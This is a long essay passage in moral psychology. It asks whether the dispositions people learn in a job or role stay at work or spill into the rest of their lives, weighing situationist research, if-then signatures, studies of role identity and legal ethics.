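Doris thinks that most people have local traits, and some of those he describes are very narrow. Candace Upton, who broadly supports his position, illustrates them in *Virtue Ethics and Moral Psychology* (2009) with labels such as "ambling-along-compassionate", for people who help when they are not in a hurry. Local traits can be useful to know about. In one of Doris's examples, a woman who knows that she is loyal to her husband only when sober will turn down dinner and drinks with a colleague who is attracted to her.

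Such narrow traits may only redescribe what a person did. If we say that someone is compassionate when unhurried, we have only repeated the result of the seminarian study. Alfano (2013), in *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics*, argues that a property with explanatory power supports predictions about new cases. We can't predict from a list of past circumstances what someone will do when she is unhurried but frightened. Hartshorne and May's results also count against the strictest version of the view. If honesty on each kind of test were an entirely separate trait, we would expect an average correlation near zero, but they found 0.23, which is unlikely to be chance in so large a sample. Doris could reply that many of the tests shared a classroom and the same testers, so a fairly narrow trait might affect several of them.

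If most traits are local, a job can easily change how someone behaves at work, but a broader change would require many separate changes. But some local traits may apply across many situations. As Upton reports, the philosopher Neera Badhwar argues that people have virtues within domains, such as their dealings with friends. She expects someone who has one virtue in a domain to have the others there too, since nobody can be just to her friends without also being kind and honest to them. On Badhwar's view, a job could damage all of someone's virtues toward clients without damaging any of her virtues toward friends.

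Christian Miller proposes instead that most people have global traits that are too good to be vices but not good enough to be virtues. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks these mixed traits combine morally positive dispositions with negative ones. For example, a person might sincerely want to relieve suffering but also badly want to avoid looking foolish. She helps when she is alone and hesitates in company, though she has the same two motives both times.

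Research on cheating fits this picture fairly well. Leisge and colleagues note that people who could cheat to the maximum often don't. Someone who reports three extra correct answers when she could have claimed ten is not honest, but she does not seem indifferent to honesty either. She may want the money and also want to think well of herself.

Miller's account may be too easy to confirm, which is the opposite of the weakness in Doris's. It can treat helping as a sign of the positive part of a person's trait and walking past as a sign of the negative part. Unless we can say in advance which part will prevail, "mixed trait" could be a name for a bundle of local traits. Evidence that the same motive, such as fear of embarrassment, affects the same person at work, at home and among strangers would support Miller's account.

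If he is right, a role could change someone broadly even if that person had no virtue for it to destroy. A junior manager who learns to dread contradicting his superiors might carry that dread into a school board meeting or a hospital consultation. Someone could easily have acquired that dread in Gioia's recall group. The job would only have to strengthen a motive that already operates in many parts of the manager's life.

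### Widespread vice and rare virtue

Tom Bates and Pauline Kleingeld argue that global vices could be common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives dishonesty and cowardice as examples. Cowardice could explain a good deal of what the experiments found, since it might keep one person seated when a stranger nearby does nothing and make another obey a scientist. A coward may still help readily when helping is safe, so the many people who helped under favorable conditions do not refute the proposal.

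A vice that allows a lot of good conduct may be no more than the absence of virtue. Alfano distinguishes high-fidelity virtues, which require near-perfect consistency, from low-fidelity ones, which only require someone to do much better than we would otherwise expect. Generosity is low-fidelity, because a generous person need not give every time. Honesty is high-fidelity, so someone who refrains from stealing in only 70 percent of the cases where she could steal is not honest. But she may not have the vice of dishonesty either, and calling her dishonest groups her with people who steal whenever they can. Those who claim that vice is widespread need a standard for vice that is about as demanding as their standard for virtue, and by such a standard many people may have neither.

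On their view, a role can do harm. A job that rewards small deceptions could make a broadly dishonest person more dishonest everywhere, but in most cases it could not corrupt a good person.

A more traditional view is that only a few people are truly virtuous. Aristotle wrote that most people avoid what is base because of the penalties and not because it is disgraceful. A little evidence about the exceptions comes from a study Alfano describes, in which Jeremy Frimer and colleagues interviewed 25 winners of a national award for extraordinary volunteering and 25 ordinary people of similar backgrounds. The award winners were more committed both to their communities' interests and to their own, and they did more to combine the two. But an interview can't show how they would behave under pressure. Alfano notes that a proper test of sainthood would require researchers to tempt and torment people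 systematically, which ethics committees would probably not approve.

Alfano also considers the claim that almost anyone can be virtuous, which makes the rarity of virtue harder to accept. If nearly everyone could acquire virtue and hardly anyone does, a theory of character should explain what usually prevents it. Work could be one obstacle. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, so someone who spends her twenties misleading customers may be learning to be dishonest. On this view, people who are still forming their characters would be most at risk. The few who are already virtuous should be fairly safe, since Aristotle held that a virtuous person acts from a firm and unshakeable character.

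### Virtue as practical judgment

Rachana Kamtekar and Julia Annas object to how situationists look for consistency. In passages quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamtekar describes virtues as dispositions to respond appropriately "in judgment, feeling, and action". These dispositions depend on practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to live. If a woman lends money to one brother but refuses another who gambles, both decisions may express the same concern, even though she may look generous in the first case and mean in the second.

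Kamtekar argues that counting outward acts can make a consistent person look erratic. Hartshorne and May scored both peeking during a party game and altering a test paper as failures of honesty, but children might reasonably regard only the second as cheating. Their scores on the two tests would then correlate poorly because they saw a distinction that the scoring ignored. Kamtekar therefore holds that researchers should judge a person's consistency by that person's own values, goals and plans.

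Taken too far, this defense would make almost any conduct count as consistent, because a clever observer can nearly always find an outlook that fits it. It also doesn't cover the most troubling results. The students who sat still after hearing a woman fall were not acting on a considered view that her injuries mattered less when a stranger was in the room. Many of them believed they would help in a real emergency, so by their own standards, and not just Doris's, they should have gone to check.

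A role could change more of a person if character depends on practical judgment than if it consists only of separate habits. Upton explains that Aristotle took practical wisdom to be a single state that guides a person in every kind of situation. If he was right, a lawyer whose work has taught her to discount other people's distress has damaged the capacity she also uses with her children. Badhwar denies that practical wisdom is a single state and thinks people can judge well in one domain and badly in another. If she is right, the same lawyer could misjudge witnesses for thirty years and still be a perceptive mother.

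## Are people's dispositions tied to particular kinds of situation?

A person can behave differently in different situations and still follow a stable pattern, like a prosecutor who is harsh at work and gentle every evening. Psychologists call this pattern an if-then signature, because if the person is in situation A, she does X, and if she is in situation B, she does Y. Walter Mischel, whose 1968 book set off the psychologists' argument about traits, came to believe that such patterns are part of personality rather than departures from it.

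Whether the prosecutor's habits at work are likely to spread depends on which feature of the situation triggers them. If only a courtroom brings out the prosecutor's harshness, it will stay there, but if evasive answers bring it out, it could appear wherever somebody is evasive.

### From a situation to a response

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, describe personality as a network of mental states that activate or inhibit one another. The network contains five kinds of state:

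- encodings, which are the categories a person uses for herself, other people and events;
- expectations and beliefs;
- feelings;
- goals and values;
- skills and plans for acting.

They use the example of a patient waiting for medical test results to show how the network operates. The patient focuses on certain features of the situation and encodes them as a threat to her health. This makes her anxious, so she looks for further signs of danger, which reinforces her sense of threat. She comes to believe that she can't control what happens and expects a bad outcome. Her anxiety and expectations then activate defensive plans, which lead to behavior. Many of these steps happen at the same time, and her behavior can change the situation she faces next, for instance if she snaps at a nurse and offends them.

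People differ in how readily each state comes to mind and in how strongly one state activates another. A second patient might encode the same wait as a dull half hour and read a magazine. Mischel and Shoda assume that these connections stay much the same as a person moves between situations, unless she learns something new, matures or undergoes a biochemical change. Different situations activate different parts of the network, so her behavior can change a great deal from place to place while her personality stays the same.

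The model can explain some apparent contradictions in a person's behavior. Mischel and Shoda describe men who are unusually sensitive to rejection. When such a man's partner pays attention to someone else, he thinks that she doesn't love him, expects her to leave, and becomes angry and controlling. The same man may be exceptionally tender toward a woman who has not yet committed to him, or toward a partner who is about to leave. On this model, both ways of behaving reflect the real man, and it is more useful to ask whether he is pursuing the same goal each time than to ask which one is real.

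Mischel and Shoda also simulated 100 people on a computer and exposed each to 15 situations. The simulated people differed only in how strongly features of the situations activated their mental states and how strongly those states activated one another. Most showed stable patterns of variation across the situations. Some also showed more of the simulated behavior overall than others, although the program gave nobody a general disposition toward it. The simulation shows only that stable differences in people's averages, like those Fleeson found, could arise without global traits.

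### A summer of observing children

The best-known evidence for if-then signatures comes from a 1994 study by Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright. Over six weeks at a residential summer camp, observers recorded the behavior of children between 7 and 13 for an average of 167 hours per child. The children had emotional disturbances, according to the Macmillan textbook caption *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*.

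To decide what counted as a situation, the researchers asked children and staff to describe particular children in their own words, and noted the conditions in these descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The conditions repeatedly differed in whether an encounter was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether it involved an adult or another child. The researchers chose five situations that covered these distinctions and occurred all over the camp: another child teasing, provoking or threatening the child; an adult warning him; an adult giving him a time-out; another child approaching him in a friendly way; and an adult praising him.

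Most children are more aggressive when teased than when praised, but a shared pattern doesn't show how individuals differ. The researchers therefore scored each child relative to the camp's norm for each situation. They then split each child's encounters into two sets, computed a profile across the five situations from each set, and correlated the two profiles. If children departed from the norm only by chance, these correlations would average zero.

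Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the norm when an adult warned him, but slightly less aggressive when another child approached him in a friendly way. His two profiles correlated at 0.89. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the others, when another child was friendly to him, and his profiles correlated at 0.49. The table below shows the averages for all the children. Its last column covers only the three unpleasant situations.

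| Behavior | Profile stability, five situations | Profile stability, three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 (not significant) |
| Physical aggression | not calculated | 0.32 |

The researchers couldn't calculate the missing figure because only one child was ever physically aggressive after an adult's praise.

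These results are good evidence that if-then signatures exist, particularly for verbal aggression and compliance, where children differed reliably even in how they responded to one unpleasant situation compared with another. But a correlation of 0.47 leaves most of the variation in a child's profile unexplained, and signatures were weakest for prosocial talk, the behavior in the table closest to kindness. We should be cautious about extending findings on aggression in troubled children over a single summer to compassion in adults over a career. *Idiographic Traits*, a more recent article on the structure of individual personalities, reports that these structures respond to situations and remain consistent over time for some people but not all.

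Mischel and Shoda found a similar division among 63 Carleton College students whom researchers had observed in classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the others. But their profiles had an average stability of nearly 0.5, while the profiles of students who considered themselves inconsistent had hardly any stability. People who say they have a definite character may be right, but they may have noticed a regular pattern in their behavior rather than uniform behavior.

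Some evidence suggests that people's behavior is stable for broader reasons than their reactions to particular situations. William Fleeson and Mary Kate Law put participants through up to 20 standardized situations and had untrained observers rate their behavior on broad personality traits. *The Interplay of Situations, Social Roles, and Virtue Expression* (2023) reports that the ratings correlated at 0.7 to 0.9 over time, and that Fleeson and Law concluded this stability did not come from highly specific reactions to repeated situations. This doesn't refute the camp study, because people can have both a stable overall level of a behavior and a stable pattern of variation around that level. But it makes it less likely that personality consists only of if-then signatures.

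### What a situation means to the person in it

Hartshorne and May classified situations by outward description, such as a classroom test or a party game. Mischel and Shoda call these nominal situations and contrast them with psychological ones, which they define by the features that matter to the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who perceives criticism both at the bowling alley and at the office and becomes defensive in both. An observer who recorded only the location would see two unrelated situations, but to the man they are the same. People can also interpret the same event differently. An adolescent who has milk spilled on him in the cafeteria may take it as teasing, while the boy behind him would have taken it as an accident.

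Suppose that we rate two lawyers' combativeness from 0 to 10 in three settings:

| | In court | With colleagues | At home | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lawyer | 9 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Second lawyer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The lawyers are equally combative on average, but they differ in how combative they are with their families and with the witnesses they question. The first lawyer looks like a clear case of containment.

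But "at home" describes the situation only from the outside. Suppose the first lawyer gets combative in response to evasive answers from someone she suspects is hiding something. She gets such answers constantly in court, but at home only on perhaps one evening in ten, when her teenage son won't say where he has been. On those evenings the conversation feels to her like a cross-examination, and her combativeness is 9, as it is in court. For her average at home to be 2, it must be about 1.2 on the other evenings.

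If her son becomes more secretive and three evenings in ten go this way, her average at home will rise from 2 to about 3.6 (0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 1.2). Her disposition will be the same, but home will resemble work more often. Her family might still reasonably say that she has started bringing her work home.

Her job could produce the same increase by changing how she encodes what people say. After years of questioning witnesses who hide things, she might hear evasion in an answer that she would once have put down to shyness. She could then react to many more people, even if her reaction to evasion stayed the same. Gioia also claimed that his job changed what he noticed, though it made him notice less. On Mischel and Shoda's model, a change in how she encodes answers is also a change in personality, because encodings are part of the network.

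The camp researchers' scoring method complicates this, because it compares each person with the norm for each situation. Suppose the typical trial lawyer scores 8 in court, 4 with colleagues and 2 at home. Relative to that norm, the first lawyer is only slightly unusual, and only in court. The second lawyer, who behaves the same way everywhere, is much gentler than the norm in court and much more combative at home, so she has the distinctive signature. Much of what people do in a role is required of everyone in that role, so we learn little about the individual from it.

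### Personality measured by role

Roles are convenient situations for researchers to study, because people generally know whether they are acting as a parent, a friend or an employee. Psychologists usually ask participants to rate themselves in each role on the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness.

In *One Personality, Multiple Selves* (1994), Brent Roberts and Eileen Donahue report that middle-aged women's views of themselves differed by role but were highly correlated across roles. In 1998, Donahue and Harary mapped how people's traits differ by role and found, for example, that people are more conscientious as workers than with their families. College students also showed different levels of the Big Five traits in different roles in two studies that Sheldon, Ryan and colleagues reported in *Trait Self and True Self* (1997). How authentic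 the students felt in each role partly predicted these differences.

People's traits can differ between roles and still correlate highly, because a correlation depends on whether people keep their positions relative to one another. If everyone were two points less conscientious at home than at work, the person who was most conscientious at work would still be the most conscientious at home.

In 2006 Dustin Wood and Roberts proposed a hierarchy that accommodates both findings. The top level is a person's general identity, or how she sees herself overall ("I am generally extraverted"). The next level is her role identities, the traits she sees in herself in particular roles ("I am extraverted with close friends"). The bottom level is her thoughts, feelings and behavior in each role. The hierarchy implies that two role identities resemble each other mainly because both resemble the general identity.

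*Cross-cultural generalizability of the Personality and Role Identity Structural Model (PRISM)* (Ching, Church and colleagues, 2013) reviews studies that compare people's general personality ratings with their ratings in particular roles. Wood and Roberts asked students to rate themselves in general, in a romantic relationship and in another important role. General ratings correlated with role ratings at 0.59 to 0.76, and the two roles correlated with each other at 0.49 to 0.61. Daniel Heller and colleagues compared adults at work and at home. General ratings correlated on average at 0.61 with work ratings and at 0.56 with home ratings, while work and home ratings correlated with each other at 0.50.

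A correlation of 0.50 is substantial but still allows for a lot of containment. If scores followed a bell curve, the more conscientious of two people at work would also be the more conscientious at home about two times in three. If the general identity were the only thing connecting the two roles, we would expect a correlation of about 0.34 (0.61 × 0.56), so it accounts for much of the resemblance but probably not all of it. Some of the rest may come from the method, since someone who thinks well of herself is likely to choose flattering adjectives on both forms, even if her colleagues and children would describe her differently.

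Ratings specific to a role also predict what happens in that role better than general ratings do. In Heller's study, people's personality at work predicted their job satisfaction better than their general personality or their personality at home. Ching and colleagues tested the hierarchy in the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, China and Japan by having participants report on several interactions a day for 14 days. The hierarchy's main predictions held in all five countries. There were only limited differences between countries, and they did not show people varying more between roles in collectivistic cultures, where many psychologists think that roles influence behavior more.

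Those studies mostly compare roles at a single point in time. Wood and Roberts also followed 62 of their original 149 participants to see how general traits, role identities and experiences in roles changed together. The traits and identities were more stable than the experiences. When experiences in a role changed, the role identity tended to change too, and changes in role identities were associated with changes in general traits. Role spillover would follow this path if a job gradually changed the whole person.

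However, we can't conclude that the changes moved up the hierarchy. A person who became more conscientious in general, perhaps by growing older, would probably also become more conscientious in each role. And if a general self-rating is little more than a summary of someone's roles, a change at work alone could raise it, just as it could raise the prosecutor's average harshness. A change at work followed by a change at home would be better evidence of spillover, preferably if the person's family noticed the change at home.

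### Is the model more than common sense?

The psychologist John Johnson complained in 1999 that Mischel and Shoda's model merely gives new names to desires, beliefs and abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses some of the same concern. People already know that they act on what they believe and want, and that a man may be touchy about criticism but not about money. *Incorporating If . . . Then . . . Signatures in Person Perception* (Mendoza-Denton and Mischel, 2005) provides some support for the objection, reporting that ordinary people use if-then signatures to infer others' motives and traits.

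Johnson is largely right about the vocabulary, but we have learned more from the measurements than from the model. Children's patterns of verbal aggression were more than twice as stable as their patterns of prosocial talk. Students who thought themselves consistent had stable signatures but were no more consistent across situations than other students. We could not have predicted either finding from common sense.

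A more serious problem is that the model can explain almost anything after the fact. If the first lawyer snaps at her son, we can say the quarrel felt like a cross-examination, and if she stays calm, we can say it didn't. The camp researchers avoided this by choosing their situations in advance and recording them as they occurred. Other researchers can try to create the relevant meaning themselves, for example by reminding people of their job before an unrelated task. But psychologists have no agreed list of situations to choose from, and Saucier, Bel-Bahar and Fernandez (2007) argue that the lack of a representative set has held back the study of situation-behavior profiles, which they call promising.

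The model also doesn't settle whether most people's traits are global or local. Philosophers such as Daniel Russell and Nancy Snow have used it to defend Aristotelian virtue against situationism, since a stable network of beliefs, goals and feelings could amount to a virtue that operates across many situations. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Harman and Doris could accept most of the model and still deny that most people have the traditional virtues. Such a network could also produce cowardice, or kindness shown only to friends.

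The question is difficult partly because a disposition can have a specific trigger and still appear in many settings. Someone who is afraid of rats will be afraid of them in the office, at the pool and in his bedroom. The first lawyer's reaction to evasive answers is similar. It would look like a local trait if she lived alone, but a much broader one if she had secretive teenagers at home.

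## If character is fragmented, does the worry about roles disappear?

Situationism gives only limited reassurance about what a job does to people. A prosecutor's harshness may be a local trait, meaning that only certain situations bring it out, but some of those situations can occur at home. Her children are spared only if the harshness stays in the courtroom, and even then it affects the people she meets there.

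### The containment argument

Harman and Doris were arguing about virtue ethics, not about jobs, but their view suggests the following argument:

1. Most people's dispositions are local, so each one operates only in a particular kind of situation.
2. People acquire the dispositions of a role in the situations the role puts them in.
3. A disposition that someone acquires in one kind of situation operates only in that kind.
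4. The situations people meet outside the role are of other kinds.
5. Therefore, the dispositions of a role stay within the role.

The evidence supports only a weaker version of the first step. In Heller's study, people's personalities at work and at home were too similar to be two unrelated sets of traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many psychologists had left the situationist movement by the 1980s and that very few would accept its original claims today. If dispositions are only partly local, we can conclude only that a role's dispositions stay partly within that role.

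Some dispositions may be global rather than local. Upton reports that the philosopher Jesse Prinz defends Harman and Doris's case against virtue ethics but thinks people's self-conceptions and political attitudes are consistent enough to count as global traits. A job could change either. Someone whose job leads him to see himself as impossible to fool is unlikely to stop seeing himself that way when he leaves work.

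The second step is roughly right, but some traits that seem to come from a role were there before the person took it on. Mejia and Skorburg point out that organizations tend to attract, hire and keep people who already fit in. If a suspicious man becomes an insurance investigator, he will probably be suspicious at home too, but the job won't have caused it.

People also go on learning a role after working hours. When they do something at work that conflicts with their values, they often justify it to themselves afterward, which makes it easier to do again. An investigator who has rejected a doubtful claim may justify the decision to himself over dinner. The effect could spread further if he tells himself that "everyone lies when there's money in it" than if he tells himself that "her story didn't add up", because the first belief also applies to his friends and family.

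### Where people learn a disposition and where they use it

The third step doesn't follow from the first. A lawyer who learns in court to react to evasive answers can have the same reaction wherever she hears them.

Suppose the investigator wasn't suspicious before he took the job. Over several years he learns that people who invent a burglary are often vague about what they lost, and he begins to distrust vague accounts of a loss. One evening his daughter comes home without her phone and can't say where she last had it. If his suspicion is triggered by a claim file, he will help her look. If it is triggered by a vague account of a loss, he may start questioning her. The disposition is local in both cases, but only in the second does it affect how he acts at home. We can call the second case cue-based spillover, because the disposition spreads to other settings where the same cue occurs.

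Some defenders of virtue already describe traits more narrowly. Upton reports that Kamtekar, in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004), suggests that virtue ethicists might do better with narrower traits, such as honesty with respect to property. A person could still show this trait in a shop, at the office and when dividing up her late mother's furniture, so a job that damaged it could affect her behavior in all three.

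However, cues at work usually come together. The investigator has a file in front of him, a manager who praises him for catching frauds, and a claimant he will never meet again. His suspicion may depend on several of these at once, in which case a vague story alone won't produce it. At home, he also knows his daughter has already lost three phones, and he loves her. Containment could fail at the third or fourth step, but the argument alone doesn't show how often it does.

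If the job has made him sensitive to this particular cue, we would expect him to be more suspicious than he used to be when a friend tells a vague story about a lost wallet, but no more suspicious of the friend's compliments.

### A job as a lasting situation

Even if the habits people learn in a role never spread beyond it, there would still be much to worry about. The average American's 42-hour working week takes up about three-eighths of waking life for someone who sleeps eight hours a night. What a person does at work may also matter more than anything they do at home. In Gioia's case at Ford, the people in danger were drivers he had never met, whether or not his work habits followed him home.

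Mejia and Skorburg argue that philosophers have overlooked this because they have concentrated on the wrong kind of influence. Finding a dime, being late and hearing a loud noise are episodic and haphazard influences, whereas those within an organization are continuous and often coordinated. The same managers stay for years, and they choose the rules, pay and promotions to encourage the conduct they want. Colleagues who have adapted to this then influence newcomers.

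They review research on four such influences: leaders, incentives, colleagues and roles. In a 1979 study of marketing practitioners, people's reports of their own unethical conduct were more closely related to what they thought their peers did than to their own beliefs. Other researchers found that companies misrepresented their finances more when they offered incentive pay and when performance fell short of their goals. Incentives can also change how people think about a decision. People who faced a weak financial penalty for breaking a rule tended to weigh the fine against the benefit, whereas people who faced no penalty tended to see an ethical question.

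These studies are mostly about behavior, so Mejia and Skorburg need a further argument to show that organizations change character. In their account, an employee first goes along with something she finds questionable. As it becomes routine, she thinks about it less, and she and her colleagues repeat justifications until they seem like plain facts. The organization's vocabulary makes this easier, for instance when everyone calls a bribe a "commission". Eventually she is disposed to perceive, feel, judge and act as the organization encourages its members to.

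Each stage is plausible, but they present the whole process as a hypothesis. They know of very few long-term studies of character in organizations, and none that measured how an organization changes its members' traits. An employee who has only learned what her boss rewards might behave the same way for years without any change in her traits, then stop when she resigns.

Whether or not the hypothesis is right, situationism gives us more reason to worry about conduct within a role. In the traditional picture, a virtuous person's firm character protects her from the influence of bad company. If Doris is right, most people have little such protection. If a passive stranger can keep them from helping someone, a department full of colleagues should be able to influence them at least as much.

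Situationists' practical advice also implies that roles still matter. Harman recommends that people improve their conduct by changing their situations rather than by trying to develop virtue. Doris's example of the wife who turns down dinner and drinks applies the same idea to a single evening. By this reasoning, choosing an employer is among the most important moral decisions a person makes, because it determines the situations that will influence her for thousands of hours.

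### Traits as wide as a workplace

The containment argument also seems comforting because the standard examples of local traits are narrow. Doris's examples include courage when sailing in rough weather with friends. If a job could produce only traits like that, it would change a person very little.

Mejia and Skorburg think that organizations produce much broader traits, which they illustrate with labels such as "Wells-Fargo callousness" and "Patagonia generosity". Someone with Wells-Fargo callousness might be callous to customers, to junior staff and to a colleague whose father has just died. We would ordinarily consider these different kinds of situation, but if the bank wants its employees to put sales first in all of them, an employee may develop a disposition that operates in all of them but not outside work.

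This part of Mejia and Skorburg's case has less evidence than the claim that organizations influence behavior. The studies they cite on how people's traits vary between roles show that people adjust to what each role demands, but not that an employee treats customers as she treats grieving colleagues. They infer most of this consistency from how organizations coordinate their influences, and accept that it requires a strong, stable culture. In a company where the sales director rewards ruthlessness and the head of customer service rewards patience, employees might have a separate disposition for each.

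It is also unclear where an organization ends. A lawyer may still treat a client as a client when they meet at a school concert. In a company town, nearly everyone an employee meets might be a colleague, a customer or the spouse of one. The more of a person's life the organization reaches, the less a trait local to it differs from a global one.

Mejia and Skorburg leave open whether these traits also affect people's lives outside the organization. They know of no study that directly confirms it but would be very surprised if it never happened, partly because people have good reasons to act consistently in different settings. Those reasons aren't evidence that people do act consistently. An employee who dislikes feeling like a hypocrite might still become more consistent, but she could do so by becoming either harder at home or softer at work.

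### Good conduct that depends on other people

In 2000 the philosopher Maria Merritt drew another conclusion from situationism, that people's relationships and social settings help to keep them good. She called this "the sustaining social contribution to character". As Upton explains, Merritt concentrated on the good conduct in the experiments, which depends on the situation as much as the bad conduct does. She thinks Aristotle's ideal of a person who stays virtuous in any company is a poor one, because someone who tried to make her virtue independent of other people would have to withdraw from much of what matters in her life.

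Merritt's view partly supports containment. If the prosecutor is gentle with her children partly because her family expects gentleness and returns it, a day of harsh questioning does not remove that support. But her job could remove it by keeping her at the office until the children are asleep, or by taking her to a city where she knows only other prosecutors. She might then become less gentle even though no disposition had spread from the courtroom, and her family would have much the same reason to complain as if one had.

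Mejia and Skorburg object that Merritt relies mostly on experiments with strangers in unfamiliar settings, which reveal little about the relationships that matter to people. This criticism is fair, but their own evidence is similarly limited, since they apply it only to subordinates in hierarchical organizations. They also object that a character trait requires settled ways of perceiving, feeling and judging, as well as consistent behavior.

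That second objection matters most when someone leaves one group of people for another. If the people around her merely prompt her conduct, it should change soon after she leaves them. If years in an organization have changed what she notices and feels, some of that change may remain after she leaves. Mejia and Skorburg suggest that researchers follow people after they leave organizations, which would help settle the question.

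Others still want virtue to depend on the person who has it. *Virtue ethics and situationism* defines virtue as proper deliberation that a person sustains for herself, and argues that more modest accounts give virtue a narrower scope than it usually has. This may be closer to Merritt's view than it seems, since someone who deliberates well and knows how much other people influence her will choose her company carefully.

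### What a lawyer has to be

If conduct depends so much on the people around us, it may seem pointless to tell a lawyer to resist her firm. Alice Woolley and Brad Wendel raised a version of this problem in their 2010 article "Legal Ethics and Moral Character". They wanted to judge theories of legal ethics by the sort of person a lawyer would have to be to follow them. This means asking whether she would function well in an ordinary law office, whether it is realistic to expect lawyers to be like her, and whether we would want them to be.

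Woolley and Wendel's targets included William Simon, who thinks lawyers should aim at justice when deciding how to represent clients, and David Luban, who denies that a lawyer's role releases her from moral obligations she would otherwise have. They argued that Simon's theory requires lawyers to be mavericks, that Luban's requires them to be moralists, and that both require them to be unusually clever and free of ordinary biases. Luban and Wendel restated the objection in their history, *Philosophical Legal Ethics* (2017), saying that a lawyer can't work in a constant state of moral arousal any more than an emergency doctor can work in constant anguish over her patients.

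Luban (2010) replied in *How Must a Lawyer Be?* that a moral theory fails if it demands the impossible, but not if it only demands something difficult. He pointed to Milgram's experiments, in which most people found it extremely hard to defy an authority to his face, even when he ordered them to hurt someone. Any morality that requires such defiance is therefore unrealistic in Woolley and Wendel's sense. But every defensible morality requires it in Milgram's laboratory, so psychological difficulty alone can't refute a moral demand.

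The argument succeeds against anyone who treats difficulty as decisive, but it is less helpful in disputed cases. We know that Milgram's volunteers should have stopped, and the difficulty of stopping doesn't make us doubt that. We are less sure whether a university's lawyer should refuse to help the university defeat a union, one of Simon's examples. Luban allows that difficulty can count against a theory when we have other grounds for doubting what it prescribes, and Woolley and Wendel think they have such grounds.

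Luban would otherwise consider how hard it was to do the right thing when deciding whether to excuse someone, but he thinks the excuse should depend on whether the pressure exploited a good or bad disposition. He is not inclined to excuse Milgram's volunteers. Following Milgram, he suggests that they continued because stopping at a high voltage would have meant admitting that the previous shock was wrong too. Jobs can draw people into wrongdoing by small steps in the same way. An employee who has approved nine slightly misleading reports has a motive not to see what is wrong with the tenth.

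Woolley and Wendel also argued that someone who can resist institutional pressure will have trouble working in any institution. Luban answers that they confuse a capacity with a disposition. A lawyer may be able to refuse an order without being inclined to refuse orders in general. Milgram's results suggest that he is right, since far fewer volunteers obeyed fully when the experimenter gave his orders by phone. Many of those who obeyed in person would presumably have resisted over the phone, and they can't all have been generally inclined to disobey.

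The same results imply that firms could make resistance much easier. Luban complains that his critics imagine a lone dissenter, when they should ask how a lawyer would manage among colleagues who shared her standards. He also favors rules that let her tell a client she could lose her license for doing what the client wants. Both would give her the kind of social support Merritt describes. By 2017 Luban and Wendel agreed that research on behavior raises the question of how to organize workplaces to put less strain on people's moral commitments, though neither accepted that situations determine what people choose.

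Keeping work habits at work matters more for Woolley and Wendel's ideal lawyer than for Luban's. Luban describes their lawyer as someone who obeys the rules of her profession even against her own convictions and can suppress the urge to pass moral judgment. That habit may be useful in her office, but it would be unwelcome in a friendship or a jury room. Luban's lawyer uses the same moral judgment at work as elsewhere, so her habits would do less harm if they spread.

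### Telling the possibilities apart

Conduct at home can mislead researchers who are looking for spillover. If nobody in the investigator's family ever loses anything, cue-based spillover will look like containment. If his children constantly lose things and can't explain how, the same spillover may look like a general loss of trust. Researchers would need to compare situations at home that contain the cue with similar ones that don't, and to rule out tiredness as the cause.

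A change of employer helps separate the effects of an occupation from those of an organization. If the investigator's suspicion depends on his company's culture rather than the work itself, it should fade when he does the same job for a more trusting insurer. Vehicle inspectors similarly adjust how many cars they pass when they move between garages. But whether his suspicion fades or continues, it could still be confined to his job, so the best evidence would come after he leaves insurance altogether.

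The table assumes that the job made him suspicious and that he wasn't already suspicious when he was hired.

| | At home | After a change of employer, in the same occupation | After leaving the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | He trusts his family and friends as much as he did before he took the job. | His suspicion continues if it belongs to the occupation, but adapts to the new company if it belonged to the old one. | His suspicion no longer shows, though it may return if he takes up the work again. |
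| Broad spillover | He is less trusting in general, including when nobody has lost anything. | He remains suspicious, even at a company that encourages trust. | He remains less trusting in most parts of his life, at least for some time. |
| Cue-based spillover | He is more suspicious of vague accounts of a loss, but otherwise as trusting as before. | His suspicion appears as often as the new job presents him with vague accounts. | He seems to have changed back until someone tells him a vague story about a loss. |

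## Do jobs change people's personalities over the years?

Jobs probably change people's personalities, but the average changes seem to be small and are hard to separate from the differences that led people into those jobs. To know whether an insurance investigator's work made him suspicious, we need to know how suspicious he was before he took the job. Researchers have therefore measured the same people's traits and jobs several years apart, and in a few cases decades apart. Most used personality questionnaires, so their results are better evidence about people's general dispositions than about how people treat others outside work.

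### Selection and change

Suppose a survey finds that sales managers are more domineering than librarians. Domineering people may be more likely to become sales managers, which is selection, or managing a sales team may make people domineering, which is change. Both can happen at once, and a single survey can't tell them apart. If researchers measure people at two times, they can estimate two equations:

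later trait = a × earlier trait + b × earlier work

later work = c × earlier work + d × earlier trait

"Work" here means some measurable feature of a job, such as how much authority it carries. The numbers a and c measure how far people keep their rank in the trait and in the feature of work, respectively. The number b measures change, and is positive if people with more authority became more domineering than we would expect from how domineering they already were. The number d measures selection, and is positive if domineering people moved into jobs with more authority than we would expect from their earlier jobs.

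Researchers usually express these numbers in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people differ. If b is 0.1, someone whose job carries one standard deviation more authority than average will end up 0.1 standard deviations more domineering than we would otherwise expect. On a bell curve, that would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

Selection continues after hiring because people also reshape their jobs. In *Vocations as a Source of Identity*, Wille and De Fruyt (2014) describe a study by Angelina Sutin and Paul Costa. Sutin and Costa found that emotionally stable people had more freedom to make decisions at work, and that over the next ten years they shaped their jobs to include still more. A researcher who surveyed these people only at the end might have concluded that freedom at work had made them emotionally stable.

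### Can lessons from work generalize?

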